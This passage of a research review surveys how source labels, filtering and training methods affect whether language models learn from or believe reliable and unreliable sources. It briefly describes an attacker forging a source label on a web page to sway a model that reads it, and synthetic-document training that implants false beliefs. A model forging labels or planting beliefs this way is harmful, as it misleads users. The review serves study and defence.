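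In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on passages that each began with a code for the source. Wikipedia, books, Amazon reviews and dozens of Reddit forums had separate codes. Given the words "A knife" and the code for horror, the model wrote about a screaming woman and a spider. Given the code for reviews instead, it praised a kitchen knife and rated it 4.0. For general web pages, the code was the page's address, and the model also responded to addresses that the researchers had made up.

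Given a passage, the model can also estimate which part of its training data the passage most resembles. This is a crude form of external criticism. But Keskar and colleagues wanted to control the topic and style of the model's writing, and their codes didn't mark which sources were reliable.

### Good and bad tags

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) directly compared labelling with filtering in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models of 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate aims: less offensive text, fewer personal details such as email addresses, and Python code that follows the official style guide. For each aim, software scored every sentence or line of code in the corpus.

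In the labelled version, Korbak and colleagues put a tag meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line, and they always prompted the finished model with a "good" tag. In the filtered version, they dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest so that both models trained on the same number of tokens.

Labelling reduced the average toxicity of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering was also effective, and it beat labelling on code style. But for personal details and code style, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method tested, judging by how closely the model's predictions matched those of a much stronger model. However, filtering did as well as or better than labelling when the models had to write working programs.

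Tags worked better when Korbak and colleagues used them from the start of training. For personal details, where a lower score is better, the model scored 0.0013 with tags throughout training and 0.0018 with tags introduced halfway through.

Longpre and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising it. In principle, tagging toxic text instead of deleting it avoids this problem, because the model still learns what insults look like, but Korbak and colleagues did not test this.

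Korbak and colleagues mention falsehoods as one kind of text that models shouldn't imitate, but they weren't part of any of the paper's three aims. Software can usually recognise an insult or an email address from the sentence alone, but not a false claim. Labelling has the same difficulty, but it makes some mistakes less harmful. If the software wrongly marks a good page as bad, filtering removes the page, whereas labelling keeps it in the corpus.

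### Storing facts from a corpus full of junk

Labels can also help a model remember facts when most of its training data is worthless. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of imaginary people, trained models on them and measured how much information the models stored. With enough training, a model could store about two bits per weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the biographies with junk, so that only one token in eight was useful. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored a twentieth as much useful information as it did without the junk. Putting one special token in front of every useful passage raised this to half as much, even though the training data didn't explain what the token meant. They compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that a model can learn on its own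 which sites are rich in facts.

Deleting the junk would have eliminated the loss, so a perfect filter would have beaten the label here. The label's advantage is that a developer can attach a site's name without knowing whether the site is any good. The label probably matters most for rare facts, because repetition also reduced the loss. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times amid the junk, the loss was only 1.3-fold even without the label.

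The model had to learn which text was worth storing. But the junk was unrelated to the biographies, so the model never had to resolve conflicting accounts of the same person.

### Web addresses as labels

Web addresses are convenient labels because web crawls already record them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested them on models with 600 million to 8 billion weights. For the first 90% of training, each document began with the name of its site, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The last 10% had no labels, so that the model would also work without them. A model trained without this last stage averaged 50.3% on ten tests when given no addresses, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

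These results are for a model with 1.6 billion weights. TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions.

| Training | Tokens | Average on ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary, with extra filtering | 160 billion | 56.0% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary, for longer | 240 billion | 56.7% | 37.8% |
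| With web addresses | 160 billion | 56.7% | 38.5% |

The labelled model therefore matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more text. It also did better than the model with extra filtering, but Gao and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from that result. Li and colleagues had already filtered the corpus, DCLM-Baseline, with the same classifier, so a second pass had less to remove. Gao and colleagues claim only that labels can add to the benefits of filtering. They trained each model only once.

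The addresses did not have to mean anything. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", the average was still 56.7%. Documents from the same site just had to share a label. Gao and colleagues don't know whether the model learned which groups of documents were most useful, or only organised what it learned better, without learning that any group was better.

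The model learned to associate real web addresses with different kinds of answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

### Which labels help?

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label on a model with 1.5 billion weights, labelling 90% of its FineWeb-Edu training text. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

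This saving reflects a small difference in scores. After 100 billion tokens, the labelled model averaged 47.8% on nine tests and the ordinary one 46.7%. The gain appeared only when five worked examples came before each question; without them, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%.

Labels giving an educational score or a broad topic did not speed up training. The team also could not reproduce Gao and colleagues' result with its own version of their method, possibly because it used a different corpus, model and testing software.

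In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that the educational scores had been too coarse. Because of FineWeb-Edu's cut-off, the original labels could only be 3, 4 or 5. When the team kept the first decimal place, training on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion, the same saving as with web addresses. More detailed topic labels also helped, but training with them took 80 billion tokens to match.

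More information did not always help. A model trained with both the address and the detailed score learned faster at first, but finished at about the level of a model trained without labels.

The team also tested each part of the address separately. The "https://" at the start didn't help. The average was 47.2% with the site's name alone, 46.9% with the rest of the address, and 47.7% with the whole address. The rest of an address often summarises the page, as in "wiki/Metadata", so some of the benefit comes from knowing the topic rather than the source. Even five meaningless tokens, the same for every document, raised the average to 47.1%. The model seemed to infer each document's quality and use the tokens to keep track of it. Fan and colleagues say they still don't clearly understand why labels work.

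A label can also go at the end of a document, so that the model has to predict it after reading the text. Other researchers have put identifiers there so that a model can cite the documents it learned from. When the team put either coarse educational scores or detailed topics there, the model matched ordinary training with 20% less text. Predicting a label is closer to practising source criticism than being given one, because the model has to judge the document. But it learns to reproduce the classifier's judgement, including its mistakes.

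Both studies tested labels on a corpus that Penedo and colleagues had already filtered heavily. The results therefore show that labels can help even after filtering, but not whether a developer could use labels and skip the filtering.

Developers have begun to label the training documents for large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an openly released model, describes labels that give each document's type, language, subject and source.

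### When labels make a model worse

People usually ask a model questions without saying what kind of source the answer should resemble. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that training with labels can make a model worse at inferring this (*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*).

Higuchi and colleagues generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined each grammar, and the labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. In the labelled versions, half of the training strings had labels. They then gave each model the beginning of a string without a label and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

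| Choices revealed in training | Given 5 symbols | Given 10 | Given 25 | Given 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To complete a string, the model has to infer which grammar produced it and then apply that grammar. These two steps correspond to the two factors in the formula above. Labels make each grammar easier to learn because the model doesn't have to guess which one produced the string, but this also gives it less practice at guessing. Given only the first five symbols of a string, models trained with three or five labels identified the grammar no better than chance. With longer beginnings they could identify it, and the models trained with one or three labels then did slightly better than the model trained without any. Training with all five labels never clearly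 helped.

This may explain why web addresses helped in Fan and colleagues' first study only when the model was given five worked examples. However, the labels did no harm on short questions in that study. A short English question usually contains much more information about its context than five symbols from an artificial grammar, so the collapse to 0% is unlikely to recur in English. A milder version of the problem could still occur with a one-line forum joke, where the model has little text to infer the source from.

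### Labels from an AI judge

A developer can label every document in a corpus for quality by having another model read them. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA had a language model score each document from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, efficiency, and "fact density / accuracy". This judge model then gave an overall score, which became a label in front of the document, ranging from "low" to "high". When the team tested the trained model, they put one of these labels in front of each question.

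In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7.5 billion weights from scratch on about 106 billion tokens. They labelled only the documents from two collections of mathematics and code, which made up about 22% of the tokens. The average score on eight tests rose from 43.1% to 48.7%, with most of the improvement in mathematics and code. The score rose from 35.8% to 50.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 40.4% to 42.7% on the broader MMLU exam. On one set of science questions, the score fell by two points.

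The improvement seems to depend on giving the model a label when it answers. In a related experiment, the team gave further training to a model that had already seen 95 billion tokens. It averaged 46.8% without a label, the same as after ordinary training, and 53.1% with the label "medium-high". The label "high" gave only 51.7%, perhaps partly because the judge's top category for code was small and full of standard, repetitive examples. The team chose the best label by looking at test scores, which slightly inflates the result, but they did the same for the ordinary model.

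Labelling the whole corpus instead of just the mathematics and code did not improve results further on average. Cui and colleagues think this is because the judge's scores were less consistent on ordinary web pages. That is a serious limitation for anyone worried about reliability, since much of the doubtful text is on those pages.

An appendix compares labelling with filtering. The team continued training the 7.5-billion-weight model on the mathematics collection, keeping only the documents in the top category, the top two or the top three. Keeping more categories gave better results. With only the top category, scores began to fall after about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly what it takes to train this model on 20 billion tokens, probably because the model had by then been trained on the same small set of documents too many times.

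This supports keeping mediocre documents when good ones are scarce, as Mohri and colleagues also found. But every version in the comparison had labels, so it doesn't show how much the labels contributed. The comparison also left out the two lowest categories, so it didn't test whether the worst documents are worth keeping.

The judge is given only a document's text, not its author, date or site, so it can't assess reliability in the historian's sense. Its score for facts also combines accuracy with the number and obscurity of the facts. It gave 3 out of 5 to a geometry worksheet that correctly stated that Los Angeles is in California, because the worksheet's facts were accurate but common knowledge. An invented article full of precise, obscure details might well score higher, which is the kind of mistake Langlois and Seignobos warned historians against.

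Cui and colleagues also tried replacing the label with a critique of one or two sentences, which raised the average from 53.1% to 55.7%. These critiques discussed only the text, but a developer could also use such a note to record a document's provenance.

### Would labels stop a model repeating a myth?

TruthfulQA provides the most direct evidence, but it is weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, labelling documents with their web addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, while extra filtering and longer training each raised it to 37.8%. The 0.7-point difference could easily be chance, since the test has at most 1,000 questions and the experiment used one model of each kind. The labelled model may have repeated fewer misconceptions simply because it was better trained.

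There is also a theoretical reason to expect limited benefits from labelling. In the earlier example of 70 wrong pages and 30 right ones, suppose that all the wrong pages carry a forum's label and all the right ones a medical site's. A model that predicts these pages perfectly will always give the right answer after the medical label and never after the forum's. But if a user asks the question with no label, and its wording doesn't suggest either source, the formula gives the right answer a probability of 30%, the same as if the pages had never had labels. Deleting the forum's pages would have raised that probability to 100%.

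Labels could still change the answer if they affected which claims the model internalises, but testing that takes a different kind of experiment. Otherwise, somebody has to tell the model which source to imitate. Korbak and colleagues did this by starting every text with the "good" tag, and a developer could similarly put a trusted site's label in front of every question. However, using one label for everything shares a disadvantage with deleting. If the model always answers like a medical site, it will make poor use of what the forum taught it about dishwashers. The developer would need to choose a label to suit each question, which requires knowing which sources are reliable on which subjects.

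An attacker could also forge a label, for example by writing "URL: en.wikipedia.org" at the top of a web page that the model later reads. Imitating a source's style may be enough. *Steerable by Design* points out that a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make an ordinary model continue like a Reddit user. The paper proposes giving the model information about the text through a separate channel that the text can't alter, which should stop a forged line from working as a label. But when nobody sets that information by hand, the model has to predict it from the text, so a good imitation might still fool it.

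## Do models come to believe reliable sources more during training?

A language model can learn to believe new statements more readily when they come from a source that has been right before, but the clearest demonstration used artificial data, and the effect was small. When other researchers trained a larger model on thousands of documents repeating a plausible falsehood, the model came to believe the falsehood even when every document began with a warning.

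### Giving a source a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) measured how far a model internalises a statement by asking it related questions. For example, a model that has internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell a visitor to go to Rome to see it.

The team fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each person's name with a random alias. Some training examples were definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz is Cleopatra. The first word of each definition was a random string that stood for the source. Other examples were questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

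| Stage | Definitions with the reliable mark | Definitions with the unreliable mark | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 people, always agreeing with the answers | 1,000 people, never agreeing with the answers | Yes |
| Second | 320 new people | 320 new people | No |

In the first stage, a definition with the unreliable mark might say that abc was Socrates, while the answers said that abc had lived in the United Kingdom. The definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them. It also had to learn which mark to trust, because the marks were random strings that had no meaning to it beforehand.

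The second stage contained only definitions, so believing definitions with one mark more than those with the other could not reduce the model's training loss. The team then asked questions about the new people, scoring the answers as if every new definition were true. The model did slightly better on people whose definitions carried the reliable mark, and the difference was statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new aliases and marks. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned how much to learn from each source although nobody had designed the training to teach that.

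The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, and the mark changed only how much it used a definition later. In the same way, a model could predict what a conspiracy site will print without believing it.

The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights. This may be because the task requires background knowledge, such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. In a simpler task about lists of numbers, a far smaller model showed a weak version of the effect. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, while results for another model, T5, were mixed. It mostly disappeared unless the person's name came last in the definition, probably because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

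In another version, 95% of the definitions marked reliable were true and 95% of those marked unreliable were false. The model still internalised false definitions marked reliable more than true ones marked unreliable, even though the training answers showed which definitions were true. Langlois and Seignobos complained of the same habit in readers who believe everything a trustworthy author writes.

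The second stage also included definitions with a mark the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unfamiliar mark than with the reliable one. It may therefore have learned to discount the unreliable mark more than the reliable one, rather than to give the reliable one extra trust. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined the two stages, the model did better with the reliable mark than with the unfamiliar one. They say they are unsure why.

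### Why would a mark change what a model learns?

The first proposed mechanism concerns gradients. An example's gradient is the direction of weight change that increases the penalty on that example fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose a definition has gradient *g* and a question about the same alias has gradient *h*. A small training step of size *η* on the definition changes the penalty on the question by about −*η*(*g* · *h*). If the two gradients point in similar directions, *g* · *h* is positive, so training on the definition also lowers the penalty on the question.

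Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns these gradients for the reliable mark. For the unreliable mark, alignment would make the answers worse. They measured alignment for the second-stage people before the model had trained on them and found it was higher for definitions with the reliable mark.

Earlier research found that training on small batches of examples favours aligned gradients. Consistent with this, the effect weakened as the batches grew and almost vanished when one batch held all the data. But the model also did worse on everything with large batches, so this doesn't establish the cause.

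The second mechanism is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with one mark in a slightly different place from definitions with the other, and learn to retrieve only from the place that has proved useful. This is compatible with gradient alignment, which would explain why training produces the habit.

To test for selective retrieval, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. The probe was meant to identify which mark an alias's definition had carried, based on the model's state as it processed a question about that alias. It failed with the usual word order. The model therefore probably doesn't check the mark when it answers, although it might still retrieve definitions only from where the reliable ones are stored.

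If so, the mark influenced what the model believed, but the model retained the belief but not its source, like the student in Wineburg's study who absorbed parts of a novel.

### When every document carries a warning

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on documents that another model generated. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

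One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models trained this way generally used such claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and stuck to them when another model argued against them. Thinking longer did not help a second model, Qwen3-32B, recover from its false beliefs.

The models resisted only the most blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. How plausible the original model found a claim predicted fairly well how deeply the trained model believed it.

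The apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference to how much the models believed the claims. Slocum and colleagues tested separate versions of the documents that attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but those rewrites also made the documents more generic.

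This doesn't directly contradict the experiment with random marks, because each of these models was trained on thousands of documents that all agreed about the claim. None of them was trained on credible and doubtful sources that disagreed about it.

Slocum and colleagues also tried telling the model that the documents were false.

| What they added | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| A sentence at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief | Lower only for the most blatant falsehoods |
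| The same sentence, plus a note identifying the false parts | Lower only for the most blatant falsehoods |
| An instruction at the top of each document to pretend the claim was true | No belief in the most blatant falsehoods, and much weaker belief on one demanding test |
| The same instruction, but in invented conversations instead of documents | The model did not come to believe the claims |

The model could interpret the warnings. When the team asked it whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. But it evidently made little use of this ability during training.

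One possible reason is that nothing in Slocum and colleagues' training showed that a warning should change the model's answers. In the experiment with random marks, earlier training had shown that definitions with one mark were useless for answering questions.

A small test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues supports this explanation. They skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as the marks. The model internalised the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who an alias was, but not when asked about facts such as the person's country, so knowing what "not" means was apparently not enough. Neither team tested whether a written warning would work better if the model had first learned to heed it.

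### Can a label separate knowing a claim from believing it?

In Slocum and colleagues' standard method, every document began with a short marker that did not indicate whether the document was true. Adding the marker made the model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but did not greatly weaken the model's belief in the claim when it was questioned. A label can therefore affect when a model mentions a claim more than whether the model believes it.

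*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model's belief depend on a label. In training, each document came after a block of text stating the false fact that the document assumed. Putting such a block in the prompt later produced stronger belief than prompting an ordinary model did. However, this belief gave way more easily under repeated challenge than belief from ordinary synthetic document training. The comparison between the two training methods isn't quite equal, because the ordinary method used 10,000 documents per fact and the one with labels used only 200 to 500.

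The conversations in which the model was told to pretend come closest to what a developer would want, because the model could train on a falsehood without adopting it. The conversational format alone doesn't explain this, since ordinary warnings in conversations again worked only for blatant falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction to pretend led the model to store the claim as part of a role, without changing its usual character. They did not test whether the model became better at recognising the falsehood elsewhere, which would be the main reason to keep such text.

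Training a model to say things it doesn't believe may also have side effects. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned models on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The models gave the wrong answers, but on multiple-choice questions they still assigned more probability to the right ones. The more strongly a model disbelieved its training answers, the more misaligned its behavior became outside the subjects it had trained on.

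Presenting a false fact as part of a coherent story produced deeper belief and less misalignment than instructing the model to assert the fact. Developers may therefore face a trade-off, because a method that prevents belief could cause misalignment. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test Slocum and colleagues' conversations, and telling a model openly that it is pretending might avoid the problem.

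All of these labels require someone to know already that a document is false. A developer who knows that can delete the document, which prevents the belief more effectively than any of the written warnings did. Unchecked text is a harder problem, because the model would have to recognise reliable sources for itself.

### Do truthful sources form a group?

A model might come to believe reliable sources more by learning truthful sources as a group, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona. The features these sources share could then take the place of a mark of reliability.

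Joshi and colleagues looked for such a group in a real model by fine-tuning Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA. They tested it on the other 164 questions, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10%, and training on two general question-answering datasets did not raise it above 39%. The model could not have learned the test answers from the training questions, so it had apparently learned to answer more like a truthful source.

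The model may also have learned a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, the proportion of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, a change within the margin of error.

They also found that a probe of Alpaca's internal state could predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model had written any of it. The probe did better than chance but was far from always right. The question alone seems to give the model some indication of which kind of source to imitate.

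In their artificial arithmetic, whichever kind of source the model was imitating, probes recovered the true answer from its internal state at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, but an unrelated answer less than half the time. The small model had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the source. If large models do the same, fine-tuning might make them more truthful just by changing which answer they output. That would also fit Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' finding that models can give a wrong answer while still favouring the right one.

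A model might learn to separate true from false statements without any information about their sources. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small network on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to represent true and false statements differently, because telling them apart helped it predict the next statement.

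This would work on real text only to the extent that errors cluster in particular sources. A model could tell that a conspiracy site is unreliable from the many checkable facts it gets wrong, but it could not catch a single mistake in a respectable reference work this way.

Slocum and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the persona hypothesis. If models grouped sources by reputation and learned more from the trusted group, they should have believed false claims more deeply when those claims were attributed to famous institutions. Only the change in technical language had any effect, which is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' concern that the group's shared features might be superficial.

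### Learning less from doubtful sources

A developer can set the training software to adjust the model's weights less for examples from sources that seem unreliable, instead of relying on the model to discount those sources. Making smaller adjustments is a compromise between keeping a document and deleting it.

In *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability*, Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2022) developed a method that requires a label for each example's source, but not for how reliable that source is. Knowing the source can help a great deal. For example, if half the examples from one of ten equally large sources are wrong and the other nine sources are entirely correct, a random example has a 5% chance of being wrong, but an example from the bad source has a 50% chance.

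The method relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise random errors. Early in training, the penalty is therefore usually higher on examples from error-prone sources. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It averages the source's recent penalties and compares them with those of the other sources, giving less weight to sources it already suspects.
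2. If the source's average is well above the others', it adds one to that source's suspicion count, *C*. Otherwise it subtracts one, but never goes below zero.
3. It multiplies the source's effect on the weights by 1 − tanh²(0.005*C*), at the standard setting.

The multiplier is 1 for a source with no suspicion and falls to 0.79 when the count reaches 100, to 0.42 at 200 and to 0.07 at 400. So the model can learn useful things from a poor source early on, and it largely stops learning from that source before it would memorise the errors.

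Capstick and colleagues tested this on images, heart recordings, house prices and film reviews. In the film review test, a network had to judge whether each review was positive or negative, and four of the ten sources had random labels. The method raised accuracy from 65.0% to 72.0%. When all the labels were intact, accuracy was about 83% with or without the method.

Capstick and colleagues did not test their source penalty on language-model pretraining, where it could penalize accurate sources. A high penalty means only that the model finds a source hard to predict, and specialist writing or an uncommon dialect may be hard to predict without being wrong. They also warn that data from minority groups can look like noise.

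The opposite mistake is to trust a source because its errors are easy to predict. Krestnikov also trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights on mathematical problems, varying only how the wrong answers in the training text were chosen. The models assigned the right answer about 55% of the probability when they could not learn the pattern behind the wrong answers, and about 43% when they could. A site that repeats the same myth would similarly become easy to predict, so a method based on penalties would probably treat it as reliable.

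## Do models use what they know about sources when documents conflict?

Language models can usually tell which of two sources is more reliable, but their answers often don't reflect this. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found models that could recognise reliable sources but had almost no ability to rely on them. Models also differ a great deal, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

### Repeating a source the model distrusts

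In August 2025 Ahdritz and Kleiman published the Synthetic Media Literacy Test, or SMeL Test. They invented 600 government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could know anything about them from training. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write documents about them in the style of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and an unattributed conspiratorial rant. Each document had a source label, usually a web address. The researchers prompted models to judge the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

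There were three tasks:

1. **Ignoring a bad source.** Only an untrustworthy document answered the question, and the model was supposed to reply "I don't know".
2. **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable document and an unreliable one gave slightly different numbers, and the model had to give the reliable one.
3. **Writing a summary.** The model had to leave out a fact that appeared only in the unreliable document.

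The table gives average failure rates for the three least trustworthy kinds of source: 4chan, fan fiction and the rants.

| Model | Ignoring a bad source | Resolving a contradiction | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 17.3% | 30.9% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 3.5% | 31.2% |
| o3 | 99.7% | 6.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 6.9% | 10.0% |

On the first task, which was the hardest, all ten models repeated the untrustworthy claim more than 35% of the time, whichever kind of source it came from. Yet every model could identify the better sources when asked directly.

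The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They were clearly better at resolving contradictions. But on the first task, o3 and o4-mini did about as badly as GPT-4o, and o3 wrote worse summaries. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same family.

A model can identify a source as non-factual in its reasoning and still use it as fact in its answer. In its written plan for one summary, Gemini labelled a fan fiction story "creative writing, not a factual source" and decided to use it only if another document confirmed it. None did, but the finished summary still mentioned a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

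Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of these pairs, compared with 20.3% of all the contradictions in the invented documents. Gemini failed on 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. The real articles were more alike in style than the invented documents, so the models may have done better on the invented ones partly by using differences in style, such as those between a 4chan post and a New York Times article.

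In many of its failures on the news articles, Gemini refused to choose. When the researchers asked why, it typically responded that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but that it didn't know the answer because the documents disagreed.

The first task probably makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. The prompt allowed only a bare answer or "I don't know", which left no room to note that a figure came from a fan fiction story. The contradictions are a fairer test, because the model always had a better answer available. All these results are for models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

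### Impossible numbers in a respectable report

A model may also trust a source because it sounds rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran more than a million trials with models from four developers. Their main comparisons cover six of these models. In each trial, the model read an office chat in which four sources estimated the same number, then gave its own estimate. In one scenario, the number was the percentage of customers a software company keeps. An analyst might say 49%, while a senior partner, a bank and a customer say 85%, 82% and 80%.

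The Source Preference Index measures how far the model followed the analyst:

SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's, and *c* is the average of the other sources' estimates. The index is 0 if the model gives that average and 1 if it copies the analyst's estimate. In this example *c* is 82.3%, so an estimate of 55% gives an index of 0.82.

To see what made the analyst persuasive, Pradhan and Goley varied the analyst's message. Some versions gave only a number, while others described a sensible method, with or without statistics. In some versions, the statistics were impossible. One gave a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to show the uncertainty in an estimate, of 48.97% to 49.03% from 2,400 customer accounts. An interval from that many accounts should extend about two percentage points either side of the estimate, and one this narrow would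 take more than ten million accounts.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a sensible method moved the models most of the way towards the analyst's number. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect. Jargon from an unsuitable method had almost no effect, so the models did judge methods to some extent.

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. All six models caught the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time.

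The flaws in the other two scenarios were harder to spot. In a marketing scenario, the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment that showed advertising in seven of 14 regions. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if the advertising had no effect. Because there are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions from 14, it could not have been below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. No model caught this error more than 23% of the time. In a public health scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in sewage and clinical cases, which is higher than such noisy measurements allow. Five models caught this error 75% to 97% of the time, and GPT-5.4 caught it 20% of the time.

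The 74% figure combines these three scenarios, whose results differed considerably. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The last three columns show the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimate. An equal share would be 25%.

| Impossible statistic | How often Opus caught it alone | Analyst's share without statistics | With valid statistics | With the impossible one |
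|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval (customers) | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| P-value (marketing) | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Correlation (public health) | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the customer scenario, the analyst had no more influence when giving the impossible interval than when giving no statistics. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave similar results. In the marketing scenario, Opus rarely recognised the flaw even when it saw the claim alone, so the problem was mostly that it lacked the knowledge, not that it failed to use it.

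The public health scenario provides the best evidence that models don't always act on what they know. Opus nearly always caught the impossible correlation of 0.97 on its own, yet it gave the analyst more influence for reporting that correlation than for reporting a valid one of 0.71. All six models did the same, presumably because 0.97 looks more impressive.

Even when a model noticed a problem in the chat, it often followed the analyst. In the customer scenario, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those trials. Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Something seems off" and then gave the analyst's figure significant weight. Turning off written reasoning in four models that allow it made little difference to how they treated the statistics.

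There are some reasons to follow the analyst. The other three sources described no method, and a reader who judges each statement separately, as historians do, could reject the analyst's interval and keep the estimate. But both numbers came from the same calculation, so an impossible interval is a reason to doubt the estimate too.

A source's motives, which historians ask about early on, also had little effect on the models. In some versions of the chat, a message revealed that a source had something to gain, such as an advertising agency that reported good results and wanted the client to double its fee. Disclosing such interests changed the index by only 0.018 on average, while adding a sensible method and valid statistics to a bare claim from an isolated analyst raised it by 0.445. The average may hide larger effects, because the disclosures concerned both the analyst and the analyst's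 rivals.

### What the model represents internally

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the internal states of Olmo 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B to find out what information the models represented as they read. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by relying on a signal specific to one subject. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

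Probes distinguished sensible methods from unsuitable ones, scoring 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for Olmo, but barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones (0.52 and 0.56). When the models read the analyst's claim alone, the scores for statistics rose to 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that reading several sources together suppresses the model's signal that a statistic is invalid.

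That conclusion may be too strong. The higher scores count a probe as successful even if its answers are consistently backwards, as they were when probes trained on the public health scenario were tested on the other two. This suggests that the models had no general signal for an impossible number, even when given the claim alone. With all four sources present, a probe trained and tested on the customer scenario scored 0.995 for Olmo. Olmo therefore represented the strange interval, but apparently not in a form that marked numbers as impossible across subjects.

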